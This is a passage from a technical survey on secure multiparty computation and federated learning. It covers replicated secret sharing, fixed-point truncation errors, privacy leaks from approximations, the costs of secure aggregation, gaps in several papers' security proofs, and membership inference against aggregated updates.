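With three servers, multiplication needs no triples. Toshinori Araki and colleagues published such a protocol in 2016, and ABY3, a 2018 framework for secure machine learning, uses it. Each secret has three additive shares, and each server holds two of them. Server A holds shares 1 and 2, server B holds shares 2 and 3, and server C holds shares 3 and 1. Cryptographers call this replicated secret sharing. For the same secrets modulo 101, the shares might be:

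| | Share 1 | Share 2 | Share 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 7$ | 41 | 92 | 76 |
| $y = 12$ | 65 | 30 | 18 |

The product $xy$ now has nine terms, and for each term at least one server holds both factors. The servers divide the terms among themselves:

$$z_1 = x_1y_1 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1, \quad z_2 = x_2y_2 + x_2y_3 + x_3y_2, \quad z_3 = x_3y_3 + x_3y_1 + x_1y_3.$$

A computes $z_1 = 78$, B computes $z_2 = 30$ and C computes $z_3 = 77$. These add up to 185, which leaves 84.

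Each server now holds one share of the product and needs a second from a neighbour. The servers first re-randomise their shares by each adding one of three random numbers that sum to zero modulo 101, say 10, 50 and 41, which gives 88, 80 and 17. A then sends 88 to C, B sends 80 to A, and C sends 17 to B. Every server again holds two of the three shares and is ready for the next multiplication.

Once each pair of servers shares a secret key, the servers can produce the random numbers without communicating. Each pair uses its key to generate a common stream of random-looking numbers. Each server then takes the difference between its two streams, and the three differences sum to zero.

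One server alone learns nothing, because it is missing one of the three shares of each secret. Any two servers together hold all three shares and can reconstruct everything, so the protocol tolerates only one corrupted server. In return, each server sends only one number per multiplication. *High-Throughput Secure Three-Party Computation with an Honest Majority* (2023) reports more than 7 billion AND operations (multiplications of single bits) per second against honest-but-curious servers.

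### Private parts that are not fully simulatable

The re-randomisation is easy to leave out because the first stage of the protocol looks secure without it. The servers compute 78, 30 and 77 without exchanging messages, so a simulator for any server's view has nothing to produce. The three results are also correct shares of the product.

Suppose the servers now open the product by publishing these shares. This should reveal only that $xy = 84$, which is true of 100 different pairs modulo 101. But C knows shares 1 and 3 of both secrets, so it can subtract 41 × 65 from A's published share, 78, and learn that $41y_2 + 65x_2 = 39$. Together with $xy = 84$, this leaves only two possible pairs, (7, 12) and (20, 85).

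The local stage fails the joint comparison of views and outputs because the input shares completely determine its output shares, whereas the ideal functionality returns fresh random shares. Definitions in applied papers can miss this failure. For example, the definition in Zhu and colleagues compares only views, even though it allows randomized functions.

One response is to re-randomise after every operation. Bogdanov, Laud and colleagues (2014), in *From Input Private to Universally Composable Secure Multiparty Computation Primitives*, found this unnecessarily strict. They define a weaker kind of privacy that simpler protocols satisfy and that still holds when protocols are composed, so a chain of them leaks nothing as long as its results stay secret-shared. They also show that, for honest-but-curious parties, re-randomising the output shares makes a private protocol universally composable.

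The saving is largest for sums of products. To compute $x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + \dots$ over a thousand pairs of shared values, each of the three servers can add up its thousand local results, re-randomise once and send a single number. Pullonen-Raudvere (2024) develops the approach further in *Foundations of Efficient and Secure Algorithm Development for Secure Multiparty Computation* and proposes an abstract model in which a designer can concentrate on the published values and the order of operations. Under certain restrictions, a proof in this model implies security in the standard one.

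### One step of logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each feature of an example by a weight, adds up the results to get a score $u$, and converts the score into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ hold a batch of $B$ examples, let $y$ hold their labels (0 or 1), and let $\eta$ be the learning rate, which sets the step length. One gradient step is then

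$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{B}\, X^{\top}\big(\sigma(Xw) - y\big).$$

Here two servers carry out the training step on shares of $X$, $y$ and $w$ that the data owners sent them. Unlike in federated averaging, no client has to compute a gradient, so the method also works when different organisations hold different columns.

Shares are whole numbers, so weights, which are fractions, must be encoded as whole numbers before they are shared. Floating-point arithmetic on shares exists but is slow. A leading protocol needs 49 rounds of communication for one addition, according to *SoK*, a survey of number formats in secure machine learning (Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle, 2025). Designers use fixed-point numbers instead. With 16 fractional bits, they store 0.25 as $0.25 \times 2^{16} = 16{,}384$. The product of two such numbers has 32 fractional bits, so the servers must divide it by $2^{16}$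 before going on, a step called truncation.

The sigmoid contains an exponential and a division, both slow to compute on shares. SecureML, a two-server system from 2017, replaced the sigmoid with a clipped line that is 0 for scores $u$ below −½, $u + \tfrac{1}{2}$ for scores from −½ to ½, and 1 for scores above ½. This function equals $\text{ReLU}(u + \tfrac{1}{2}) - \text{ReLU}(u - \tfrac{1}{2})$, where $\text{ReLU}(v)$ is the larger of $v$ and 0.

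To compute a ReLU, the servers must find out whether a shared number is negative, and neither can tell from its own share. Pentyala and colleagues give an example modulo 256, where 251 stands for −5. If one server's share is 201, the shared number could be 5, if the other share is 60, or −5, if the other share is 50.

In their solution, the dealer gives the servers shares of a random mask $r$, and the servers again open a masked value, $v + r$. For $v = -5$ and $r = 100$, they see 95. The sign of $v$ depends on the top bits of the opened number and the mask, and on whether subtracting the mask's lower bits from those of the opened number requires a borrow. It does here, because 95 is less than 100. The servers therefore have to compare a public number with a secret threshold. The dealer splits this comparison function into two short keys, a technique known as function secret sharing. Each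 server evaluates its own key locally, and the two results are shares of the answer. Two Beaver multiplications then complete the ReLU, which takes three rounds in total, with each server sending 320 bits.

The whole step then runs as follows:

| Line | Calculation | Sub-protocol | Opened values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $u = Xw$ | matrix multiplication | $X - A$ and $w - b$, both uniformly random |
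| 2 | divide $u$ by $2^{16}$ | truncation | none, if each server truncates its own share |
| 3 | $s$ = clipped line of $u$ | two ReLUs per example | masked scores and masked factors, all uniformly random |
| 4 | $h = s - y$ | local subtraction | none |
| 5 | $g = X^{\top}h$ | matrix multiplication | $h - b'$, uniformly random ($X - A$ is already public) |
| 6 | divide $g$ by $2^{16}$ and multiply by $\eta/B$ | truncation | none |
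| 7 | $w \leftarrow w - g$ | local subtraction | none |

If $\eta/B$ is a power of two, such as 0.5/128 = 1/256, line 6 is a single truncation by a few more bits.

For a batch of one example with features (1, 2) and label 1, weights of (0.5, −0.125) give a score of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The clipped line maps this score to 0.75, so the error is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. The gradient is (−0.25, −0.5), and a learning rate of 0.5 gives new weights of (0.625, 0.125). The true sigmoid of 0.25 is about 0.562, which would have given (0.719, 0.313). The approximation can change a single step noticeably, although both versions move the weights in the same direction.

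To apply the composition theorem, a designer describes the step in the hybrid model, with trusted calls for the matrix product, the truncation and the clipped line. Each call takes shares and returns fresh random shares of the result. A single server sees only its own input shares and uniformly random numbers, which a simulator can draw itself, so the extra premise of Corollary 7 holds. If every real sub-protocol is private in the joint sense, the designer can replace each trusted call with its real sub-protocol, and a server learns nothing from the real step beyond its share of the new weights.

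The same argument covers 10,000 steps in sequence, as long as the servers open the weights only at the end. The target function differs from textbook logistic regression because it uses a clipped line and whatever rounding the truncation protocol actually performs. Some published proofs have handled that rounding incorrectly.

### Truncation

SecureML's truncation method needs no messages. The first server divides its share by the required power of two and rounds down. The second server negates its share, does the same and negates the result. Suppose the numbers wrap around at 256 and the servers want to divide 37 by 16. The exact answer is about 2.3, and the outcome depends on the shares:

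| First server's share | Second server's share | Local results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 92 | 12 and −10 | 2 |
| 210 | 83 | 13 and −10 | 3 |
| 20 | 17 | 1 and −14 | −13 |

The first two totals are acceptable roundings. The third is badly wrong, which happens whenever the first server's share is smaller than the secret, as it is for 37 of the 256 possible shares. Designers make such failures rare by using numbers much larger than any secret, but rare failures add up over long computations. In *Curl*, Santos, Mouris and colleagues examined the truncation in CrypTen, a widely used framework. The truncation fails with probability $2^{-16}$ for 48-bit values in 64-bit arithmetic. One run of the language model GPT-2 needs at least $2^{20}$ truncations, so they expected 16 failures and measured 15.83 on average. The failure probability also counts towards the error of the composed protocol.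 With $2^{20}$ calls at $2^{-16}$ each, the bound from the previous section exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

Careless experiments have hidden this problem. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues report that the influential system Piranha recommended 26 fractional bits in 64-bit arithmetic, and that later researchers found its experiments had not sampled the random shares properly. If products stay below $2^8$, the failure probability can reach 1 in 16 with 26 fractional bits, but is at most about 1 in 67 million with the 15 bits that the later work suggests. *On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* traces incorrect precision settings in many other papers to the same mistake.

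The security problem arises even when truncation succeeds. In the table, the secret 37 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 16. The first server's share leaves 9 in the first row and 2 in the second. Unless truncation fails, the total rounds up exactly when the secret's remainder is larger than the share's. Over all possible shares, this happens with probability 5/16, as the usual definition of probabilistic truncation requires.

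Many proofs therefore claimed a functionality in which the trusted party tosses a private coin and rounds up with probability 5/16. In the real protocol, a server whose share is 201 can tell that the total rounds down, but in the ideal process the trusted party still rounds up with probability 5/16. The server's view and the output each have the right distribution separately, but their joint distribution differs between the two settings. Li and colleagues identified this flaw in 2023, and according to Santos and colleagues it affects several widely used protocols.

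Some systems responded by switching to exact truncation, which always rounds the same way but needs more communication. Orca instead uses separate randomness for the rounding. Santos and colleagues kept the protocols that need less communication and changed the functionality. In their version, a trusted party picks a random cutoff, rounds up if the secret's remainder exceeds it, and reveals the cutoff to the adversary. They prove that one efficient protocol, by Escudero and colleagues, securely computes this functionality for honest-but-curious parties. The proof is in the stand-alone setting, so it supports sequential composition but not universal composability.

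With this repair, the target function for the whole training run must also leak the cutoffs. The final weights depend on how each truncation rounded, and a corrupted server has the cutoffs, so a simulator for the full run needs them too.

Santos and colleagues argue that the cutoffs add nothing to what random rounding already reveals. Their formula gives the same statistical distance after several runs with and without cutoffs, but the two distances are equal only for a single run. For two secrets whose remainders lie at 50% and 60% of the range, the distance after two truncations of the same secret is 0.11 from the rounding results alone and 0.19 with the cutoffs. The extra leak matters only if the parties open several truncations of one value, which they never do in the gradient step above. The security proof for the modified functionality does not depend on this argument.

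Random rounding can help training. Rounding to the nearest value discards any weight change smaller than half the smallest storable unit, while random rounding preserves it on average. Santos and colleagues cite an experiment in which 16-bit training nearly matched 32-bit floating point when it used random rounding, but was inadequate when it rounded to the nearest value.

### Approximations that reveal more

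An accurate approximation can still leak private information. Suppose hospitals agree to publish the number of patients with some disease, and the exact count is 4,000. They use a fast approximate method that returns 4,000 if patient 17 is healthy and 4,001 if patient 17 is ill. The result is accurate to within 0.03%, but anyone who knows the exact count learns patient 17's diagnosis.

Joan Feigenbaum and colleagues defined the missing requirement in *Secure Multiparty Computation of Approximations* (2001). An approximation is private with respect to an exact function if a simulator can generate the approximate output from the exact output alone. A secure protocol for computing the approximation does not ensure this, because it hides everything except the approximate output.

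For a single prediction, the clipped line meets the requirement. Anyone who knows the exact sigmoid value can compute the score $u$ from it and then apply the clipped line, so the approximate prediction reveals nothing new. Training may not meet it. Because the two functions give different outputs for the same scores, two datasets could produce identical weights when trained with the sigmoid but different weights when trained with the clipped line. A simulator given only the sigmoid weights could not then generate the clipped-line weights. The approximate model does not necessarily leak more in practice, but a designer should name the approximate training procedure as the target function, and anyone measuring leakage should test the model that the protocol produces.

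Designers can also make the approximation more accurate. Santos and colleagues read functions such as the sigmoid from a public table. The dealer picks a random position $r$ and gives the servers shares of a list that contains a 1 at position $r$ and 0 everywhere else. The servers open only one masked number, $x - r$, shift the list by that amount so that the 1 moves to position $x$, and multiply the list by the table entries. The method also compresses the table, which works well for smooth functions. The result is still an approximation, so the requirement of Feigenbaum and colleagues still applies.

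### What training costs

A secure computation takes time for local work, for waiting on messages and for sending data. Pentyala and colleagues write this as

$$T \approx T_{\text{comp}} + R\,\tau + \frac{S}{\text{BW}},$$

where $R$ is the number of rounds, $\tau$ is the network delay per round, $S$ is the amount of data and BW is the bandwidth.

By their counts for each sub-protocol, the logistic-regression step takes five rounds if truncation is local, one for each matrix product and three for the ReLUs. With 128 examples and 100 features, each server sends about 114 kilobytes the first time it uses a batch and about 12 kilobytes in later passes, when $X - A$ is already public. If the servers are in distant cities with a 50-millisecond delay, they wait a quarter of a second per step, or about 42 minutes over 10,000 steps. Logistic regression under MPC is therefore practical even over slow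 connections.

Neural networks require far more computation, and secure prediction is much more advanced than secure training. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues consider secure prediction practical for many models, citing a system that classifies more than 10 images per second from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. At 10 images per second, one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 36 hours, even without computing gradients, and training usually takes dozens of passes.

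The drug model of Pentyala and colleagues takes under 10 milliseconds per prediction, but that time excludes the dealer's preparation work and assumes public weights, so the matrix products need no communication. Each prediction involves 12,624 comparisons, and each comparison uses a key of about one kilobyte per server. Each server therefore needs nearly 13 megabytes of keys per prediction, or more than a terabyte for one pass over 100,000 examples. The servers cannot reuse these keys, because the masks must be fresh. Ma and colleagues reduced the size of such keys by 20–24% for language models and made predictions 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as the previous best system of this type.

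Research on secure training still uses fairly small models. *Leveraging Multi-Party Computation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Jiang, 2026) develops faster protocols for training image networks among four parties and decision trees between two. To test the accuracy of the image networks, Jiang trains AlexNet, a 2012 design, for nine passes over CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels.

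## Which function a federated protocol's proof certifies

The logistic-regression protocol described above keeps the weights secret-shared until training ends. Its proof therefore covers the function most readers would expect, which takes the data as input and outputs the final model. Most federated systems reveal other values during training because this makes it far more efficient. Corollary 7 can still apply to them if the target function includes every revealed value among its outputs, of which there can be millions.

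### Three designs and their outputs

Some systems, such as SecureML, keep everything shared and open only the final weights, $w_T$, after $T$ rounds.

Federated averaging with secure aggregation reveals the sum of the clients' updates, $s_t$, in every round $t$. Clients compute their updates locally in ordinary arithmetic, so the protocol only has to protect the addition. The server needs each sum in the clear because it must send clients a new model before the next round.

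When organisations hold different columns of the data, they often jointly compute a score or an intermediate representation for each example in the batch and reveal these values, $Z_t$, to the party that holds the labels. That party can then apply the sigmoid and calculate the prediction errors in ordinary arithmetic, which avoids slow comparisons on secret shares.

The table lists each design's outputs, where $P_t$ is the list of clients that took part in round $t$. The last column assumes a model with 100 weights, batches of 128 examples with one score each, and 10,000 rounds.

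| Design | Outputs over $T$ rounds | Recipient | Numbers opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stays shared | $w_T$ | owner of the model | 100 |
| Sums opened every round | $(P_1, s_1), \dots, (P_T, s_T)$ | server | 1,000,000, plus the lists of participants |
| Scores opened to one party | $Z_1, \dots, Z_T$ and $w_T$ | holder of the labels | 1,280,100 |

The number of opened values is only a rough guide to leakage, because each sum mixes the data of many clients, while each score belongs to one example and the label holder knows which customer or patient it describes.

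The server sees the sum of the updates in every round, so the target function has to include those sums and not only the final model. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and training takes two rounds. On one dataset the updates sum to 3 and then to −1. On another they sum to 1 both times. Both runs end with a weight of 2, so a simulator that receives only the final weight cannot know which sums to produce.

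### How secure aggregation works

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known protocol for revealing only the sum of clients' updates. The protocol is designed for phones, which often lose their connection and cannot contact each other directly, so the server relays all messages between them and computes the sum.

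The protocol hides each update behind masks that cancel in the sum. Every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each client also adds a self-mask of its own. In this example with three clients, totals wrap around at 100:

| | Client A | Client B | Client C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 7 | 12 | 30 | 49 |
| Mask of A and B | +58 | −58 | | 0 |
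| Mask of A and C | +24 | | −24 | 0 |
| Mask of B and C | | +83 | −83 | 0 |
| Update with pairwise masks | 89 | 37 | 23 | 49 |
| Self-mask | +35 | +61 | +16 | 12 |
| Number sent to the server | 24 | 98 | 39 | 61 |

The server adds 24, 98 and 39 modulo 100 to get 61. It then learns the self-masks, subtracts their total of 12 and is left with 49, the sum of the updates.

A real update may have a million entries, and its masks must be equally long. To avoid sending the masks, each pair of clients uses Diffie–Hellman key agreement to agree on a short seed, which both expand into the same mask of random-looking numbers. Each client generates a secret key and a matching public key, and the server distributes the public keys. Each client in a pair combines its own secret key with the other's public key, and both get the same seed. The server receives only the public keys, from which it cannot feasibly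 compute the seed.

When a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel. If C disappears before sending its number, the masks 24 and 83 remain in the numbers from A and B. To prepare for this, each client splits its secret key into shares at the start and sends one, encrypted, to every other client. Any $t$ shares are enough to reconstruct the key, while fewer reveal nothing about it. If C drops out, the remaining clients send the server their shares of C's key, and the server recomputes C's pairwise masks.

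This recovery would be dangerous without the self-masks. Suppose C is merely slow, and its number arrives after the server has reconstructed C's key. With pairwise masks alone, C would have sent 23. The server could undo the masks by adding 24 and 83, which gives 130 and wraps around to 30, C's update.

With the self-mask, C's late number is 39. If the server removes the pairwise masks, it gets 46, which is C's update plus a self-mask of 16 that the server doesn't know. Clients also expand their self-masks from seeds, which they share in the same way as their keys. At the end, the server requests shares of the self-mask seed for every client whose number arrived, and shares of the secret key for every client whose number did not. An honest client never releases both kinds of share for the same client.

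If C drops out, the server has 24 and 98, which add up to 22 modulo 100. It subtracts the self-masks 35 and 61 and the leftover pairwise masks 24 and 83. The result is −181, which is 19 modulo 100, the sum of A's 7 and B's 12.

The protocol uses four rounds of messages against honest-but-curious parties. In order, the rounds carry public keys, encrypted shares, masked updates, and the shares needed to remove the masks. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit entries per update, a client exchanges 1.73 times as much data as it would by sending its update unprotected.

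### What the aggregation theorem covers

The functionality that Bonawitz and colleagues prove secure has more outputs than the sum. Let $x_u$ be the update of client $u$. Let $U_1$ be the clients that published keys, $U_2$ those that distributed shares, $U_3$ those whose masked updates arrived, and $U_5$ those that helped with the unmasking. $U_4$ matters only in the version against malicious parties and otherwise equals $U_3$. The server's output is

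$$\Big(U_1, \dots, U_5,\ \sum_{u \in U_3} x_u\Big) \quad \text{if } |U_3| \ge t,$$

and the five sets alone if fewer than $t$ updates arrive. For any coalition of the server and fewer than $t$ clients, a simulator can reproduce the coalition's view from this output and the coalition's own updates.

The server therefore knows which clients took part and at what stage each one dropped out. The theorem takes the dropouts as given, whatever their cause. If phones with a lot of data tend to be slow and miss the deadline, the pattern of dropouts reveals something about the data, and the proof does not bound how much.

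The threshold also guarantees only that at least one honest client contributes to the sum, because the sum covers at least $t$ clients and the coalition has fewer than $t$. If the threshold is 100 and the sum covers 99 colluding clients and one honest client, the coalition can recover the honest client's update, as in the five-client average, without violating the theorem.

The 2017 protocol's theorem for a curious server gives a computational guarantee, which holds only if the server's computing power is limited. TU Berlin's *The Threat Model for Federated Aggregation* wrongly calls the guarantee information-theoretic, meaning that it would hold against unlimited computing power. A server with unlimited power could work out the clients' secret keys from their public keys and remove the pairwise masks. Since it receives the self-mask seeds of the remaining clients anyway, it could then read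 every update in the sum.

A separate theorem by Bonawitz and colleagues shows that a coalition of clients without the server learns nothing about other clients' updates from the aggregation, during which they receive only keys, encrypted shares and lists of participants. The theorem covers only a single aggregation. A proof for the whole training run has to count the models that the server sends out afterwards as part of the clients' outputs, because a client can subtract one model from the next to get the average update.

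### Why secure calls do not make one secure function

Many papers on decentralised learning, in which clients exchange sums with their neighbours instead of a central server, appear to assume that a protocol made of secure sums is itself secure. Dekker, Erkin and Conti (2023), in *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning*, refute this with a small example. Three colluding parties each run a perfectly secure sum over two of three private numbers, and they obtain

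$$\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 7, \qquad \theta_1 + \theta_3 = 13, \qquad \theta_2 + \theta_3 = 8.$$

The coalition can add all three equations and halve the result to get a total of 14. Subtracting each sum from 14 then shows that $\theta_1$ is 6, $\theta_2$ is 1 and $\theta_3$ is 7.

Dekker and colleagues quote Bogdanov and colleagues' remark that "the composition of ideal functionalities is no longer an ideal functionality". The remark is consistent with Canetti's Theorem 5, under which the three answers remain visible. If the target function outputs only the total, 14, the extra premise of Corollary 7 is false, because nobody can derive 7, 13 and 8 from 14.

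According to Dekker and colleagues, researchers who recognise the problem usually solve it by hiding the intermediate values. Federated averaging cannot hide them without a design change, because the server uses each sum to produce the next model.

### Opened values that the proof leaves out

*Cloud-based Federated Boosting for Mobile Crowdsensing* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) has a gap in its proof that comes down to a single phrase. The protocol trains XGBoost models, which are series of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. A tree divides records by questions such as whether a person is under 40. To choose a question, the central server compares many candidates. For each one, it needs two sums over the records that would go to the left branch: $G_L$, the sum of the first derivatives of the prediction error, and $H_L$, the sum of the second derivatives.

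Users mask their contributions much as they do in secure aggregation. Intermediate machines called edge servers add up their users' masked values, and the central server receives the results in the clear. The proof's premise is that everything in the parties' views consists of uniformly random shares "except the XGBoost parameters", and its conclusion is that a simulator can generate the views from random numbers. But the central server's view includes $G_L$ and $H_L$ for every candidate question, and these are not random.

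The omitted values can reveal one person's age and label. Suppose the trees predict a yes-or-no label with the usual logistic error, and every prediction starts at 0.5. Each record then adds 0.25 to $H_L$, and either subtracts 0.5 from $G_L$ if its label is 1 or adds 0.5 if its label is 0. If $H_L$ rises from 7.25 for "under 40" to 7.5 for "under 41", exactly one person in the group is 40. If $G_L$ also falls by 0.5, that person's label is 1. The central server sees these sums separately for each edge server. In the paper's experiments, 300 users shared ten edge servers, so each sum covered about 30 users.

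To extend the proof to the whole system, Wang and colleagues cite a lemma that a protocol is perfectly simulatable if all its sub-protocols are. This works if the sub-protocols' results stay secret-shared, but not if the protocol opens them, as in the earlier example that computes $xyz$ and reveals $xy$. A correct theorem for this system is possible, but its target function would have to output the two sums for every candidate question and every edge server.

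FedV, a system for vertically split data, also reveals more than the gradient it is meant to compute. It uses functional encryption, in which each decryption key belongs to a particular function. Someone who holds the key for $f$ and an encryption of $x$ can learn $f(x)$ but nothing else about $x$. Chen, Modi and colleagues (2023), in *Quadratic Functional Encryption for Secure Training in Vertical Federated Learning*, examined what FedV reveals in each round. The server, which they call the aggregator, sends each client the weights for its own columns. The clients return encrypted partial predictions, from which the aggregator decrypts the prediction error for every example in the batch:

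$$u = y - X_0w_0 - \dots - X_{N-1}w_{N-1}.$$

Here $y$ holds the labels, and $X_i$ and $w_i$ are the columns and weights of client $i$. The aggregator then obtains a key for $u$ and decrypts $u^{\top}X_i$, which gives the gradient. The aggregator's outputs over $T$ rounds therefore include $T$ batches of individual errors as well as $T$ gradients. If the predictions are probabilities and the labels are 0 or 1, an error is positive exactly when the label is 1, so the errors reveal every label.

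The keys cause a further leak because a key from one round also works on encrypted data from other rounds. The aggregator can therefore multiply the errors from one batch by the features of another, which training never requires. A batch of 128 examples has 128 unknown values per feature, and each key gives the aggregator one linear equation in them. With keys for 128 linearly independent error vectors, it could solve for every value. A proof that treats each decryption as a separate secure call would miss this leak, because the aggregator can use keys and messages it already has to make calls outside the protocol's instructions.

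Chen and colleagues replace both decryption steps with a more powerful scheme. Each entry of the gradient is a weighted sum of products of two data values, and the scheme decrypts such sums directly. The aggregator then learns the gradient but not the errors, and new keys in every round prevent it from mixing batches. However, the aggregator still receives $T$ gradients. The design relies on a trusted third party to generate the keys, and assumes that neither this party nor the aggregator colludes with anyone.

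### Opened values that authors judge harmless

Other papers acknowledge the opened values but argue, on weak grounds, that they reveal nothing important. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Based on Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption* (Ma, Naas and colleagues, 2021), devices encrypt their weights under a joint public key. The server adds the encrypted weights and can decrypt the sum only if every device contributes a decryption share. In the paper's test, ten devices trained a model with 492 weights to detect falls among elderly people. Training converged within ten rounds, so the server learned at most 4,920 sums in total.

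The paper's first theorem states that a curious server cannot infer any private information about the devices' data. The supporting argument is that encrypted weights and decryption shares look random, and that the sum does not leak information on individual weights. The randomness can support a proof that the server learns only the sum, if the simulator receives the sum and chooses decryption shares that match it. But encryption cannot establish that the sum leaks nothing about individual weights, because the sum is the protocol's output.

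The weakness is clearest when all but two devices collude with the server. The coalition can subtract its own weights from the total to get the sum of the two honest devices' weights. Ma and colleagues consider this "no privacy risk for individual data", but if each weight must lie between 0 and 1 and the two add up to 1.9, both are at least 0.9. If the coalition can guess one device's weight from other information, it can calculate the other's from the sum.

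Fu, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *BLINDFL*, separate the two questions more carefully. Their system has two parties. Party A holds some columns, while party B holds the other columns and the labels. The weights for both sets of columns stay secret-shared, and the parties jointly compute

$$Z = X_A W_A + X_B W_B,$$

which B receives in the clear. B feeds $Z$ into the rest of the model, which it runs alone, and returns the derivatives in encrypted form so that the parties can update their shares. The main theorem states that the protocol securely computes a functionality that gives $Z$ to B and nothing to A in the forward step. This is an accurate account of what the protocol opens.

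Fu and colleagues note that this theorem does not cover what B can learn from $Z$ and its derivatives, so they add a second theorem, which states that infinitely many values of $X_A$ and $X_AW_A$ are consistent with what B sees. This guarantee is weak because B can learn a lot about A's data without being able to determine any value exactly. Suppose two customers have identical entries in B's columns, and their scores are 1.4 and 0.9. B's columns contribute the same amount to both scores, so the difference of 0.5 must come from A's columns. If the scores had been equal, B would have learned that A's data contribute equally for both customers. Fu and colleagues designed the system to hide $X_AW_A$ from B because it shows which customers have similar features. The second theorem holds even though B learns these differences.

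The paper also describes a version in which the parties run the rest of the model jointly, so B does not see $Z$. It focuses on the version that reveals $Z$ to B because that is more efficient, and reports that its system is more than 50 times as fast as earlier work.

Counting equations has a similar weakness, because a system with fewer equations than unknowns can still determine some of the unknowns. Dekker and colleagues give the example of $\theta_1 + \theta_2 + \theta_3$ and $\theta_1 + \theta_2$. These are two equations with three unknowns, but subtracting the second from the first gives $\theta_3$ exactly. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2022) rely on counting equations in *EFMVFL*. Their system gives each party the gradient for its own weights in every round and gives the label holder the total error. Their proof for the complete algorithm reuses the proofs for its parts. To argue that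 the gradients are safe, they say that a party cannot calculate the other party's data if it can write down fewer equations than there are unknowns.

The label holder also tells the other parties to stop when the total error falls below a threshold. The number of rounds therefore depends on the data, but the theorem for the complete algorithm does not include it among the outputs.

### A checklist for reading a proof

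1. List everything that each party sees in the clear during one round, including lists of participants, errors and stopping signals. Repeat the list for every round.
2. Find the target function in the theorem and compare its outputs with this list. If the theorem covers only one round or one sub-protocol, write out the function for the whole run.
3. For each opened value that is not an output, ask how a simulator could generate it from the outputs. If it can't, the proof does not cover the protocol.
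4. Check that the proof for the whole protocol does more than cite the security of its parts, unless all intermediate results stay secret-shared.
5. Subtract the inputs of the largest permitted coalition from the output and see how many honest parties remain in it.
6. Look for separate evidence behind any claim that an output is harmless. It is not enough that many inputs could have produced it.

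## What the sums opened in each round reveal

The security proof for secure aggregation does not limit what the server can work out from the sums it receives. A server that follows the protocol can sometimes tell from a single sum which of two candidate updates a client sent. By combining sums from many rounds, it can also identify which clients hold a particular record.

### Telling two updates apart in one round

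In the sum, the other clients' updates hide each client's update much as random noise would, but how well depends on the number of entries in the update. Suppose 100 clients take part and every entry of every update is either 1 or −1. The server knows that one client, the target, sent either a particular update or the same update with every sign reversed. The other 99 clients' entries are random.

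If updates have one entry, the target adds 1 or −1 to a random total that is typically about 10 away from zero, so the server can do little better than guess. If updates have many entries, the server can multiply each entry of the sum by the matching entry of the candidate list and add up the results to get a score. The target's contributions to the score all have the same sign, so their total grows in proportion to the number of entries. The other clients' contributions partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that number.

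| Entries per update | Target's contribution to the score | Typical contribution of the other 99 | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or −1 | 10 | 46% |
| 100 | 100 or −100 | 99 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 or −1,000 | 315 | 0.07% |

Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, analysed the general case. They write the sum as $x_0 + y$, where $x_0$ is the target's update and $y$ is the total of the other $n$ clients' updates. The server has to decide whether $x_0$ was $x$ or $x'$. When $n$ is large, $y$ approximately follows a normal distribution, and the server's success depends on one number:

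$$\Delta = \sqrt{(x - x')^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x - x')}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the entries of $y$ vary and how they vary together, so $\Delta$ is the distance between the two candidates relative to the noise. If the server makes its two kinds of error equally likely, each has probability $\Phi(-\Delta/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is 31% at $\Delta = 1$ and about 2% at $\Delta = 4$.

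If an update can be any vector up to a certain length, the two updates that are easiest to tell apart have $\Delta \ge 2\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of weights in the model. Keeping $\Delta$ to 1 would therefore take at least four other clients per weight, or four million per round for a model with a million weights. This is far more than federated learning on phones typically uses. Aggregating the model in smaller pieces doesn't help, because the server can combine the evidence from all the pieces.

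Ngo and colleagues tested the attack on the first round of federated averaging with 60, 70 or 90 clients. They used two models, one with 210 weights that predicted a yes-or-no label from census-style records, and one with 7,850 weights that recognised handwritten digits. The server simulated 25,000 client updates to estimate the mean and variation of the noise, then used these estimates to decide between two candidates. For the smaller model, both error rates could be as low as 0.5% at once, and for the larger one they were lower still. Going from 60 to 90 clients made little difference.

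These error rates limit any claim that the sum is differentially private. An attack with a false positive rate FPR and a false negative rate FNR rules out every guarantee with

$$\varepsilon < \ln\frac{1 - \delta - \text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}}.$$

With both rates at 0.5% and a negligible δ, this means ε must be at least about 5.3 after a single round. Ngo and colleagues found that even at ε = 7, δ would have to exceed 0.1, whereas Google's keyboard models used a δ of $10^{-10}$.

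The test favors the server, which knows both candidates exactly. The experimenters also searched thousands of simulated updates for the pair easiest to distinguish. The candidates come from different local datasets, so telling them apart is easier than detecting whether a single record was used, which is the usual goal of membership inference. The experiment therefore shows that secure aggregation does not guarantee strong privacy for every possible client, but it does not measure how much a server would learn about a typical one.

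### Average leakage and the exposed client

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, studied the average case and reached a more reassuring result. They measured leakage by mutual information, the average amount by which seeing the sum reduces uncertainty about a client's update. For $N$ clients who each send the gradient of a batch of $B$ records, one version of their bound for a single round is

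$$I \le \frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B} + \frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}.$$

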